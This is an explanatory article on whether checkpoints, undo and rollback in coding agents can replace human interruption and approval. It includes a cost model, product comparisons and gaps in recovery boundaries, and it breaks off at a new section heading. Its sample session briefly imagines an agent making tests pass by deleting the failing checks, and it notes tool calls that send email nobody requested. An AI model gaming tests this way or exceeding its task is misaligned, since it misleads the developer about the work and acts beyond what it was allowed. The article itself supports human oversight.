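# Checkpoints, Undo and Rollback as Substitutes for Interrupting AI Agents

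## What interrupting an agent and rolling it back involve

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It edits files, runs commands and calls outside services, whereas a chatbot returns text that a person may use or ignore. The person who gave the agent its task can watch, redirect it or walk away. Coding agents, which write and repair software, are the clearest example because their makers publish detailed manuals for them.

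An agent that misreads its task can do a lot of work in the wrong direction before anyone notices. The user can interrupt it while it works, or let it finish and, if the result is bad, go back to an earlier saved state. Many agent products now save these states automatically, and some of their makers present this as a reason to stop supervising every step. How good a reason it is depends on what returning to a saved state restores.

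### One session, from prompt to review

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would probably run the project's automated tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to verify the fix.

Each such action, taken through a tool, is a tool call. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it cannot read or change a file directly. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, for example to run a command. The program around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model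 produces a message for the user instead of requesting another tool call.

That message ends the turn, which is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Bolin notes that a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. On screen, it can still look like one question and one answer.

The developer now reviews the work by reading the closing message, looking through the changes line by line, and perhaps running the program herself. If she finds that the tests pass only because the agent deleted the checks that were failing, she will want her old files back.

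### Before, during and after the turn

The developer could have acted sooner through approvals. An approval is a human's permission for one action, given before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In the sample session, it would wait for an answer at the edit and at both test runs, unless the developer had already allowed the test command in her settings. The auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking. Approval is no longer the default in Claude Code. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in a mode where a classifier, an automated filter, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user.

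An interruption is a human stopping or redirecting an agent during a turn. Pressing Escape in Claude Code stops the agent at once and cancels the running tool call. The developer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, and the model receives it within the same turn, as soon as the current tool calls finish. Neither action reverses what the agent has already done. If she presses Escape after the agent has edited two of five files, those edits stay and she has to decide what to do with them. She also has to be watching at the right moment and recognise from a half-finished job that it is going wrong.

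After the turn, the developer can judge the result and roll it back. This requires a checkpoint, which is a saved state tied to a point in the run. A snapshot is the stored copy of files, a database or a machine that the checkpoint refers to. Rollback returns a system to an earlier checkpoint, and rewind does the same to a conversation. In Claude Code, the developer presses Escape twice, picks one of her earlier prompts from a list, and chooses whether to restore the code, the conversation or both.

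The choice matters because, as Bolin explains for Codex, the prompt for each new turn includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. If a developer restores only her files, the failed attempt stays in the prompt. That can be useful as a record of what did not work, or it can be a nuisance if the conversation itself had gone off course.

Products differ in how often they save checkpoints. Anthropic's agent creates one at every user prompt, which suits someone who wants to discard a whole turn. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, saves a snapshot after each tool use, according to its manual page *Checkpoints*, so three edits in a row give three points to return to.

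### Repositories and recovery boundaries

Many of these features are built on Git, the version-control program that most software projects already use. A Git repository stores a project's files and the history of their changes. Programmers keep copies of the repository on their own machines and exchange changes between the copies.

A commit is one recorded state of the project in that history, with a note from its author. Programmers usually commit when their changes form a coherent unit, and they can later restore the files to any commit.

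A shadow repository is a second repository where an agent product stores snapshots separately from the project's history. The product can then save the files after every small step without filling the project's history with half-finished work. Cline and Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, work this way.

The recovery boundary is the set of things a rollback restores. If the checkpoint is a snapshot of files, rolling back restores only those files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the security of agent rollback, defines the boundary formally. It models an agent system as a set of components P₁, …, Pₙ, each with a state that changes on its own schedule. The conversation may be one component, the project's files another, and a running program a third. A checkpoint records the states of some subset K of these components, and K is the recovery boundary.

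Suppose the user rolls back at time t. Every component in K returns to its recorded state. A component outside K will often keep its present state, though it may also restart, or the system may rebuild it from some other source. The outside world, W, lies beyond all the components and stays as it is at time t. The agent therefore resumes with some things as they were at the checkpoint and others as they have since become. Enlarging K reduces this mixture but never removes it, because even a checkpoint that covers every component does not restore W.

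The products that Wu and colleagues examined differ in how much their checkpoints save. Some save only what the agent framework manages, such as the conversation and the list of pending steps. Coding agents commonly save the workspace, which is the project's files. The most extensive checkpoints save a whole isolated machine, including its memory and running programs, and take more resources to create and store.

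A database can lie inside one product's recovery boundary and outside another's. Anthropic lists databases, deployments (software put into live service) and calls to outside services among the remote systems whose changes Claude Code cannot checkpoint. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the manual page for an online service for building and running applications, includes connected databases in the saved state. Because a wider checkpoint may recover a database that a file checkpoint misses, it helps to reserve the term "outside world" for what lies beyond every recovery boundary the user controls, such as a recipient's mailbox, a bank or another company's server.

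In the sample session, an ordinary task can easily have effects that restoring files doesn't undo. Suppose one test writes a record to a database on the developer's machine, and another, carelessly written, sends an email through a live account. The agent ran the suite at the start and end of the turn. When the developer restores her files, the source code returns to its earlier state, but the database still holds the new records and two emails have gone out. Nobody asked the agent to send email, and the edited files don't show that it did.

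### How checkpoints became a standard feature

Text editors had undo by the 1970s, and Apple required it in standard Macintosh applications from the start. This kind of undo reverses a command the user has just given and whose effect is visible on the screen, whereas restoring an agent checkpoint reverses a batch of actions that someone else's software performed, possibly while the user was away.

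The makers' own announcements put the arrival of the feature in coding products between late 2024 and late 2025:

- Replit (2024) launched an editing tool called Assistant on 13 December 2024, with automatic checkpoints and one-click rollback. It has since retired Assistant, but its main agent makes checkpoints too.
- Cursor (2024), the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, announced on 17 December 2024 that checkpoints would now survive a reload of the editor, so the feature itself is somewhat older.
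- GitHub (2025) announced chat checkpoints for its Copilot assistant in the editor VS Code on 7 August 2025. These restore both the workspace and the chat history.
- Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code on 29 September 2025, as it announced in Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025).

Command-line tools have followed the same pattern. GitHub's Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace each time the user enters a prompt. By August 2026, Wu and colleagues could examine twelve agent systems with some form of checkpoint and rollback. Cline turns checkpoints on by default, but according to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI leaves them off until the user enables them.

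Checkpoints came alongside features that let agents do more without asking. Cursor's December 2024 release also introduced "Yolo Mode", in which the agent runs terminal commands automatically. Anthropic said its checkpoints would let users delegate longer and more ambitious tasks, since they could always return to an earlier state of the code. Both companies offered rollback as part of the case for giving agents more autonomy.

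### The substitution claim

In its strongest form, the argument for replacing interruption with rollback is that a user who can easily discard any result only needs to judge results. It assumes that a rollback restores everything a turn changed and takes only a few keystrokes, and that the user can tell a good result from a bad one. Under these assumptions, a bad turn does no lasting harm once she discards it, so interrupting it halfway would only have saved some running time and computing costs. Approvals look even less useful, since each one requires her to predict an action's effect when she could wait and observe it.

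In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early research case for letting an agent act and checking the result afterward. They argue that this "post-facto validation" is in many cases much easier than "pre-facto validation", which means checking an action before it runs. It is hard to work out what code will do by reading it, and often easier to look at what it did. They built a prototype system for running agents' actions around this idea, with undo as a central part. They also suggest letting users demand that a task either complete in full or leave the system as it was at the start. Saving every intermediate version would take a lot of resources, so they propose grouping actions and saving the state once per group.

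Cline makes the strongest commercial version of the claim. It says the user can let the agent move fast and roll back if something breaks, instead of reviewing each change before approving it, and that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." The manual recommends turning on auto-approve for file edits and commands, letting the agent work through the task, and reviewing the final result. If something is wrong, the user restores the last good checkpoint and gives more specific guidance.

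This is largely right for file edits. If an agent restructures forty files badly and the snapshot covers all forty, the user loses some time and money but none of her code. Watching the agent make each edit would not have been worth her time.

### The objection

For many turns, a rollback cannot restore everything the agent changed, although the claim that rollback can substitute for interruption assumes it can. Some tool calls affect the outside world in ways a rollback cannot reverse. These effects happen as soon as the call is made, which may be hundreds of calls before the human reviews the work at the end of the turn.

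Patil and colleagues built their paper around the example of an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. They concede that after a short time nobody can unsend an email. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible, for instance by having the system keep a local copy of each email before deleting it. For actions with no such remedy, they fall back on what they call damage confinement, which limits in advance what the agent can do. A user might let it read email but not send any, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to a bank account. This is sensible, but it means that the early case for judging results afterwards still relied on a form of prior permission for actions that could not be undone.

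Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code, where checkpoints cover file changes and permission settings govern actions on remote systems. Cline's recommended routine is harder to defend because it waives approval for commands as well as file edits, while relying on snapshots of project files for safety. A command can change a remote database, publish a package or send a message, and restoring the project's files doesn't undo any of these.

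## When undoing afterwards costs less than watching

Watching an agent takes attention on every turn, while undoing its work takes effort mainly when a turn goes badly. Database designers have long faced a similar choice between preventing problems and repairing them. Kung and Robinson, in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting transactions run without locks and backing them out after a conflict, "hoping" that conflicts would be rare. A small model shows when the same approach takes less effort than watching an agent.

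### The two totals

Take a single turn. With probability p the agent makes an error that causes a loss L if nobody deals with it. A user who watches the turn pays w in time and attention, and catches a share q_w of errors before they do harm. Her expected cost is:

Watching = w + p(1 − q_w)L

A user who lets the turn finish pays v to review the result. She catches a share q_r of errors while a rollback can still help. The rollback costs r and removes a share c of the loss, so an error she catches costs r + (1 − c)L, and one she misses costs the whole of L. Weighting the two outcomes by q_r and 1 − q_r gives:

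Review with undo = v + p[q_r·r + (1 − q_r·c)L]

The term c expresses the recovery boundary as a number. It is 1 if a rollback repairs all the damage and 0 if it repairs none. Subtracting one total from the other shows that undo is cheaper when:

p(q_w − q_r·c)L < w − v − p·q_r·r

The right-hand side is the effort saved by not watching, which does not depend on the loss L. The left-hand side is the extra damage the user can expect from acting late, which grows with L. When L is large, the saved effort is small by comparison, and undoing afterwards is better only if c > q_w/q_r.

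So if the watcher and the reviewer catch equal shares of errors, even a rollback that recovers nearly everything loses to watching once L is large enough. The reviewer has to catch more errors than the watcher to make up for the damage the rollback doesn't undo. Patil and colleagues' case for judging results afterwards amounts to claiming that v is low and q_r is high. Their case doesn't determine c, so they also needed damage confinement.

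Skill at reviewing finished runs is also a poor guide to skill at supervising live ones. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI supervisors on failed runs that had finished and on runs still in progress. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing the finished runs but the weakest of five at live supervision. The researchers told the models that the finished runs had failed, which an ordinary reviewer would not know, so the test did not measure q_r itself.

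### A code change and a production database

The figures below are illustrative. Both cases use p = 0.1, w = 30, v = 10, q_w = 0.6, q_r = 0.8 and r = 5, with all costs in the same unit. The threshold for c is therefore 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

| | Code change | Production database task |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (L) | 200 | 100,000 |
| Share a rollback removes (c) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Cost of neither watching nor reviewing (pL) | 20 | 10,000 |
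| Cost of watching | 38 | 4,030 |
| Cost of review with undo | 15.2 | about 6,010 |

For the code change, watching costs 30 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 200 = 38, and review costs 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.24 × 200) = 15.2. Ignoring the agent altogether costs 20, which is also less than watching. Review would cost less than watching even if the rollback recovered nothing. With these figures, though, it costs less than ignoring the agent only if c is above 0.65.

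The ranking reverses for the database task. Not watching saves 20 in effort but adds 2,000 in expected damage, because the rollback recovers only half of what the agent destroys. With c at 0.5, the two policies break even at a loss of 980, and watching is better for any larger loss.

This break-even point also shows why it matters who bears the loss. Suppose a contractor runs the database task and would bear only 500 of the 100,000 loss. For him, watching costs 50 and review costs 40.4, so he chooses review, and his client carries the extra risk. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this kind of mismatch between a worker and an institution. In its model, a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how hard to check its output can rationally delegate more than the institution would want. Small differences in checking ability can make the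 worker switch abruptly from one way of working to another.

Their model assumes, however, that a worker who finds an error redoes the task and that the error has done no harm in the meantime. In the terms used here, c is 1 and r is the cost of doing the work by hand. These assumptions are reasonable for an unsent draft report, but not for a live database.

### Restore costs that depend on timing

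The fixed restore cost of 5 is a simplification. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model in which an agent works through a sequence of steps and pauses at selected points for the user to confirm its progress. If something is wrong, the user searches forward from the last confirmed step for the first error and corrects it. The agent then redoes everything from the corrected step. Solving the model gives the pause points that minimise the expected total time.

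In a study with 48 participants, these pauses cut average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, compared with a single check at the end. They saved about 29% when the error came early but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Restoring after an early error takes a lot of work because the agent has built so much on top of it, so r should rise with the number of steps between the error and its discovery.

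This is evidence against leaving all checking to the end, even where rollback works perfectly. But the study's design favoured the pauses. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, compared with one turn in ten in the illustrative cases. The agent's execution also made up 78% of the measured time, and a user who does other work while the agent runs wouldn't lose most of that. Lost time was the only harm in the study, so it cannot show how to handle other kinds, such as a deleted database.

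Restore cost can also depend on what has happened outside the system since the agent acted. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives an example in which reversing an order costs 3 units if the goods have not shipped and 12 if they have. A user who relies on undo may not know r until she needs to undo something.

### What the cost model leaves out

Restoring an earlier version can destroy good work along with bad. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and tried several ways of recovering the original. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot brought back the original text but erased the later edit. A merge that compared the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping changes unresolved. The longer a shared file waits for review, the more legitimate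 work a simple rollback may remove.

Reviewers also reject good results. If a reviewer wrongly discards 5% of good turns, each containing work worth 50, then with the restore cost of 5 this adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 55, or about 2.5, to the average cost of a turn. Undo still costs less for the code change. Asking the agent to fix a nonexistent fault is also risky, because *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents damage correct work when someone falsely tells them it is wrong.

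Damage may also grow until somebody notices it. If an agent changes how a shop calculates prices, each order placed before the review adds to the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a conceptual cost formula that includes this kind of spread:

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that run without review, c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors compound. If β is zero, the lowest-cost policy is to review everything when h exceeds c_r and nothing otherwise. If β is positive, the lowest-cost policy can be to review some actions and let others run. The formula has no term for undo, so an error that a checkpoint could erase counts the same as an irreversible one.

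Users may take more risks because undo exists. For the code change, this carelessness would have to raise the error rate p from 0.1 to about 0.54 before review lost its advantage over watching at the original rate. The greater danger is that a user used to discarding bad code will hand over the database task in the same way.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, keeping people vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. A lower p reduces the expected loss, but it may also raise w, or reduce q_w if nobody pays for the extra vigilance.

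Finally, the cost model treats an interruption only as a way to catch errors, but users can also use one to tell the agent what they want. After a run went badly astray, one participant in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study said that if it had stopped earlier, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were." Rolling back restores the files, but the agent still needs that clarification.

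Users also change their minds. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) measures the loss from a changed request as the effort of compensating for earlier actions plus the value of abandoned work. Its method goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and that the agent cannot exactly reverse. In tests with simulated tools, it matched the quality of starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Correcting the agent during the run can therefore save work that the user would throw away by waiting until the end, but it cannot help with irreversible actions the agent has already taken.

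### Free running inside the boundary, approval outside it

The cost model so far applies to a whole turn, but an ordinary turn mixes file edits with actions that affect other systems. The user can instead choose a policy for each action.

Suppose she will review the whole turn at the end in any case. Before a particular action, the agent could ask for her approval, which costs her k and stops a share q_a of errors. If the action has its own error probability p_i, loss L_i and recoverable share c_i, asking pays when:

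k < q_a·p_i[q_r·r + (1 − q_r·c_i)L_i]

The expression in brackets is the cost of an error under review with undo. The condition assumes that the final review catches its usual share of the errors the approver missed, which is optimistic if both checks tend to miss the same errors.

For the code change, the expected cost of errors after review and undo is 5.2. Even a perfect approver could save no more than that, so requesting approval for each of the forty edits would be worthwhile only if the requests cost less than 5.2 in total. Most file edits should therefore run without approval. If an action leaves the recovery boundary, c_i is 0 and there is nothing to restore, so the condition becomes k < q_a·p_i·L_i. A mass email to customers easily meets this condition. Under the resulting mixed policy, the agent runs freely inside the recovery boundary and asks before taking actions that leave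 it.

The boundary is a convenient rule of thumb, but the inequality shows where it fails. A harmless request to a weather service crosses the boundary but isn't worth asking someone to approve. A change to the only copy of a valuable dataset may deserve approval even if there is a snapshot, because the reviewer could miss the error later.

Suppose that in the database case all the danger lies in one command, approval costs 2, and the approver catches 60% of errors. The total cost falls to about 2,412, compared with 4,030 for watching and 6,010 for review with undo. Most of the gain comes from having two chances to catch the error. Watching the whole turn and then reviewing it would cost about 2,440, so approval protects nearly as well with much less effort.

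Sometimes the dangerous action can wait until the final review. If the reviewer still caught 80% of errors, and did so before the command ran, the total would be about 2,010. That figure is optimistic, because she would be judging a proposed command without seeing its effects. Zhai and colleagues also recommend scheduling irreversible steps late. Postponing the command fails if later steps need its result, though *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests holding only those steps while the rest continue.

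Waghmare and Sufi have built a version of the mixed policy. Their software sorts tool calls into five classes of reversibility. It applies the user's existing permission rules to calls that only read or whose effects can be exactly restored, and prompts the user about everything else. In tests on recorded agent runs, it would have prompted the user 1,904 times across 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 times for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. It covered all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but the whole improvement depended on treating web access as a possible way for data to leak.

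The mixed policy therefore saved no approvals in these runs, likely because few of the actions were exactly restorable. Waghmare and Sufi classified a separate collection of tools, and their draft labels put only 31 of the 203 tools that do more than read in that class. Coding agents spend much of their time editing files, so the saving should be larger for them, but this experiment did not test that.

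Asking for fewer approvals matters for safety as well as convenience. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything, so the extra requests can make the outcome worse. In the inequality, q_a falls as the number of requests rises, which is another reason not to ask for approval of edits that a checkpoint already covers.

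Approving actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, at a company willing to risk 250,000 dollars a day. Checks on individual orders let the agents exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4. When many agents share a budget, the user also needs a running total of what they have committed.

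## File checkpoints and Git-based restore in coding agents

Letting an agent edit files without asking only makes sense if the user can get the old files back. The two main ways coding agents save them are copying each file just before editing it and recording the whole project folder in a shadow repository. Both work well while the agent uses only its editing tools, but they differ when it runs shell commands, which can change any file without those tools.

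### Copying the files the agent edits

Claude Code's checkpoints depend on three editing tools, called Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. According to Anthropic's manual for developers who build on the agent, Claude Code backs up a file before one of these tools changes it. If the user later rewinds to an earlier prompt, Claude Code restores the files it modified and deletes the files it created. The storage needed depends on how much the agent edits, not on the size of the project.

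Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one. Until then, according to Anthropic, the user can resume the session and still rewind. After that, a rewind can fail and restore nothing.

The program makes no backup when a shell command changes a file, for example when the agent uses `sed -i` to replace text. But if an editing tool had already modified the same file in the main conversation, rewinding restores the saved copy and so removes the command's changes too. Whether a rewind undoes a command's changes can therefore depend on which files the agent had edited first, and few users will keep track of that. The rewind menu shows the option to restore code only when there are tracked changes to reverse. If a turn changed files but the menu shows only the option to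 restore the conversation, something other than an editing tool made the changes.

Cursor and Kiro, Amazon's code editor, follow a similar design. Cursor stores its checkpoints on the user's machine, tracks only the agent's changes and cleans up old copies automatically. According to a reply in the support thread *Cursor 3*, the current generation of the editor still makes a checkpoint at every prompt where the agent changes code. Kiro takes a snapshot of a file each time a built-in tool modifies it, but doesn't track changes made by shell commands or by MCP tools, which outside programs supply to the agent through a shared standard.

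These products don't record the user's own edits, but a restore can still erase them. Kiro replaces the whole file when it restores a checkpoint, and warns that this also discards any changes the user made by hand or with a formatter after the agent edited the file.

### Committing the whole workspace

A shadow repository is stored elsewhere on the disk but tracks the project's working files. To make a checkpoint, the agent's program has Git compare those files with the previous snapshot and commit the result to the shadow repository. Git identifies stored files by their contents, so an unchanged file takes up no more space in the next snapshot.

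Cline makes such a commit after every file edit and every command, and includes files that the project's own repository doesn't track. If a command deletes a file, an earlier snapshot still has it. Cline warns that in very large repositories the checkpoints may use a lot of storage and slow the agent down, and suggests considering turning them off if that happens. Wu and colleagues report that Cline has no default limit on how many checkpoints it keeps. Including untracked files also creates a privacy risk, since programmers often leave passwords and local settings untracked on purpose, and the shadow repository may hold copies of them.

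Nous Research's general-purpose agent, Hermes, has much tighter limits. According to the company's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, checkpoints are off by default because most users never roll back and the stored copies add up. If the user turns them on, Hermes saves the project before its file tools run and before any command on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm` (delete) and `mv` (move). It makes at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn. It keeps up to 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB across all projects, and removes a project's checkpoints after seven days without activity. It skips files over 10 MB and directories with more than 50,000 files. The file-size limit stops datasets and trained models from filling the store, but these files may take the longest to recreate.

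Hermes also tries to avoid the problem that Kiro warns about. It records a fingerprint of each file as its tools last wrote it, and during a rollback it skips any file that no longer matches, on the assumption that the user has edited it since. A file that the agent changed with `sed -i` wouldn't match either, so Hermes would treat the change as the user's and leave it in place. The user can force a full restore, but that also overwrites their own edits.

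Kiro's command-line tool combines the two designs. It uses a shadow repository but tracks only files modified during the session, and it deletes the repository when the session ends. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes two kinds of restore. The default reverts changed and deleted files but keeps any file created since the checkpoint. A "hard" restore also deletes those new files, so the workspace matches the checkpoint exactly. The default is safer for new work worth keeping, but it can leave behind parts of a failed attempt, such as a stray test that still runs with the others.

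Gemini CLI, Bob Shell, Tabnine CLI and Qwen Code have nearly identical checkpoints. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, each Gemini CLI checkpoint contains a commit in a shadow repository, the conversation so far and the tool call that was about to run. After a restore, the program proposes that tool call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. IBM's *Checkpointing* and Tabnine's *Checkpointing* describe the same three parts for Bob Shell and Tabnine CLI, and use the same sample checkpoint name. Qwen Code's *Checkpointing* also follows this design. All four tools leave the feature off by default.

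| Product | When it saves | What it saves | How long it keeps the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt, with backups before edits | Files its editing tools change | 100 checkpoints per session, about 30 days |
| Cursor | At each prompt where the agent changes code | The agent's changes | Until an automatic cleanup |
| Cline | After each edit or command | The whole workspace | No default limit |
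| Kiro CLI | At each turn, with smaller steps inside it | Files modified in the session | Until the session ends |
| Hermes | Before edits and listed commands | The project, minus large files | 20 per project, 500 MB in all, 7 days |
| Tabnine CLI | While a file edit awaits approval | The whole project | Until the next session starts |

### Six actions under two designs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace the part of a web application that handles dates. The agent runs the tests to see where things stand, which gives Cline a snapshot of the starting state. It then does six things:

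1. It edits an existing source file with an editing tool.
2. It creates a new source file in the same way.
3. It deletes an old source file with a shell command, without having edited it before.
4. It installs a package, which is code that someone else has published for reuse. The installer downloads the package into the project folder and adds it to the project's list of packages.
5. It commits the changes to the project's own Git repository.
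6. It pushes the commit, which means copying it to the repository on a server that her colleagues share.

The developer dislikes the result and restores her files to the starting state. Going by the two makers' documentation, this is what happens:

| Action | Claude Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Old contents return | Old contents return |
| Create a file | New file disappears | New file disappears |
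| Delete a file by command | File stays missing | File returns |
| Install a package | Package and list entry remain | Changes in the project folder disappear, others remain |
| Commit | Commit stays in the history | Commit stays in the history |
| Push | Commit stays on the server | Commit stays on the server |

Claude Code reverses two of the six actions, while Cline reverses three and most of a fourth. Package installers can also write files elsewhere on the machine, and Wu and colleagues note that workspace checkpoints generally leave out installed system state, running services and files outside the workspace. Even within the project, Hermes's shadow repository is less complete than Cline's. It excludes the folder where JavaScript projects keep downloaded packages, so a rollback would leave those packages in place.

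The partial restore in Claude Code may be worse than it looks in the table. It brings back the developer's original source file but not the old file that the agent deleted. If the source file depends on the deleted one, her application won't run, although it worked before the agent's turn and may have worked after it. She could then overestimate how much damage the agent did.

Under both designs, her files return to their old state, but the latest commit still contains the new version. Git therefore shows the restored files as uncommitted changes that undo the agent's work. She can commit them, but if she doesn't understand where they came from, she might discard them and bring the bad version back. Meanwhile, her colleagues can already download the pushed commit.

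The right approval settings therefore differ between the two products. Cline can restore files that a command deletes inside the workspace, so it has less reason to ask before running the command. With Claude Code, the same command needs either an approval or a recent Git commit. Both agents should ask before pushing.

### Gaps that are easy to miss

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a job. In Claude Code, subagents use the same editing tools as the main agent, but the session's checkpoints usually don't capture their edits. The main exception is a "forked skill", a packaged routine, when it runs in the foreground during the user's own turn. Anthropic tells users to reverse uncaptured edits with Git. A Cursor user reported in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that restoring a checkpoint reversed only the main agent's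 changes. This is a single report about a test build from March 2026, so it may not apply to released versions. The gap in Claude Code is well documented, and it grows as agents hand more work to subagents.

Rewinding one Claude Code session could also remove work from a parallel session. A session's checkpoints normally don't capture edits from another session on the same project, but they may if both sessions change the same file.

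When Claude Code rewinds, it skips symbolic and hard links and warns the user how many it skipped. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else, and a hard link is a second name for the same stored file. Some package managers and configuration tools create many of these links in a project. According to Anthropic, rewinds before version 2.1.216 wrote and deleted through the links, so they could alter files outside the project. Skipping the links restores less but avoids these unintended changes.

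Hermes has a similar safeguard for repositories inside other repositories. A checkpoint of the outer project may store only a reference to the inner one, without its uncommitted work. In that case, Hermes blocks a full rollback before changing anything. It also blocks rollback when the agent's commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, because it takes no checkpoints there.

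Tabnine warns that checkpointing in its command-line agent "will silently fail" if Git isn't installed, so the user may not find out until she needs a snapshot that doesn't exist. iFlow's agent displays a message in this situation.

Cursor's cloud agents, which work on a remote machine, have no restore button. A support reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* explains that this is by design, because the agents' changes don't affect the user's local workspace. The reply adds that, even in local sessions, the button appears only after the agent finishes generating. A user who sees a local run going wrong must therefore stop the agent before rolling anything back.

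Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy work. IBM and Roo Code, which makes a coding agent for code editors, both warn that restoring overwrites unsaved changes. In Roo Code, restoring the files and the conversation together can't be undone. Hermes takes a snapshot of the current state before each rollback, so the user can undo the rollback if she picked the wrong checkpoint.

### When auto-approve switches checkpoints off

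Like Cline, Salesforce offers checkpoints as a reason to trust auto-approve. It tells users of its coding agent, Agentforce, to rely on the setting "more confidently, knowing you can always roll back". A Tabnine CLI user who relied on auto-approve would have no checkpoints to roll back to.

Tabnine CLI makes a checkpoint while a proposed file edit is waiting for the user's approval. In its auto-approve setting, called YOLO mode, the agent runs each tool immediately, so there is no wait and, according to Tabnine, no checkpoint. A user who enables checkpoints in her settings and then starts the agent in YOLO mode might assume that she can restore any edit she dislikes, but she can neither refuse a file edit beforehand nor roll it back afterward.

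It is less clear whether Gemini CLI has the same gap. Google also ties the checkpoint to approval, saying it happens "when you approve a tool that modifies the file system", but doesn't state what happens when the agent never asks for approval. Osmani (2026), in *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks*, describes a snapshot before each tool execution that modifies files. That would seem to cover YOLO mode, but the description is general and he doesn't tie it to any approval setting. This evidence is not enough to assume that Gemini CLI makes checkpoints in YOLO mode.

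A user can test whether checkpointing works in YOLO mode by enabling it in a throwaway project, starting the agent in that mode, having it write one file and then running `/restore`. If the list is empty, no checkpoint was saved for that write. IBM similarly recommends trying a restore on a non-critical project before relying on the feature in Bob Shell.

She should also test the intermediate setting. Google's *Core concepts* defines an "auto-edit" mode, in which the agent changes files without asking but still needs confirmation for shell commands. File edits don't pause for approval in this mode either, so a checkpoint that depends on the pause might be missing.

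iFlow CLI, which has the same `/restore` command, avoids this gap in YOLO mode by finishing a checkpoint before each file edit runs. However, iFlow documents a different gap. If the user confirms edits in a preview window in her code editor, the program makes no checkpoint, because she has already checked the changes. Checkpoints therefore protect her from edits she never saw, but she has none to restore if she later regrets an edit she approved this way.

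Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans on 18 June 2026. It remains available to companies with enterprise licences and to users with paid API keys. Lyalin and Mullen warned that Google's replacement, Antigravity CLI, wouldn't match every feature at first, and they didn't list checkpoints among the critical features carried over. Tabnine has stopped active development of its command-line tool and plans only critical updates until the end of 2026.

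### What ordinary Git commits add

The makers of these products don't present checkpoints as a replacement for Git. Cursor says, "Checkpoints are not version control." Anthropic describes them as a tool for quick recovery within a session and tells users to keep using Git for permanent history and collaboration.

Checkpoints are temporary. Claude Code eventually deletes its snapshots, and Kiro CLI deletes them at the end of the session, so neither will still have them when a bug surfaces two months later. Checkpoints also usually sit on one machine and are lost if its disk fails, whereas a pushed commit is also stored on a server.

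Commits are also easier to understand later, because they carry messages and usually hold finished pieces of work. An agent's checkpoint is taken when a prompt arrives or a tool runs, which may be halfway through a change. Checkpoints are convenient for discarding the last ten minutes of work, but a colleague looking for the origin of a fault would learn little from forty of them.

A commit made before the agent starts also fills several of the gaps above, because Git compares the files themselves, whichever tool or agent changed them. In the six-action example, the developer could use such a commit to recover the file that Claude Code failed to restore, as well as any files a subagent had changed, provided Git was tracking them. Osmani therefore recommends Git as the main safety net for important projects, with checkpoints as a convenience for quick undo.

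Commits leave out files that Git doesn't track, and they can't bring back work that nobody committed. Cline's snapshots can cover both, and the developer doesn't have to remember to make them. An agent with shell access can also run Git commands that destroy uncommitted work or parts of the history, so a shadow repository outside the project is useful even to someone who commits often.

Nous Research suggests giving each Hermes session its own Git worktree and using checkpoints as an extra safeguard. A worktree is a second working folder attached to the same repository, usually on a separate line of development called a branch. The agent edits files there, leaving the developer's own folder unchanged. If she rejects the result, she can delete the worktree and its branch without separating the agent's edits from her own.

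## Snapshots of databases and machines, and agents that restore them

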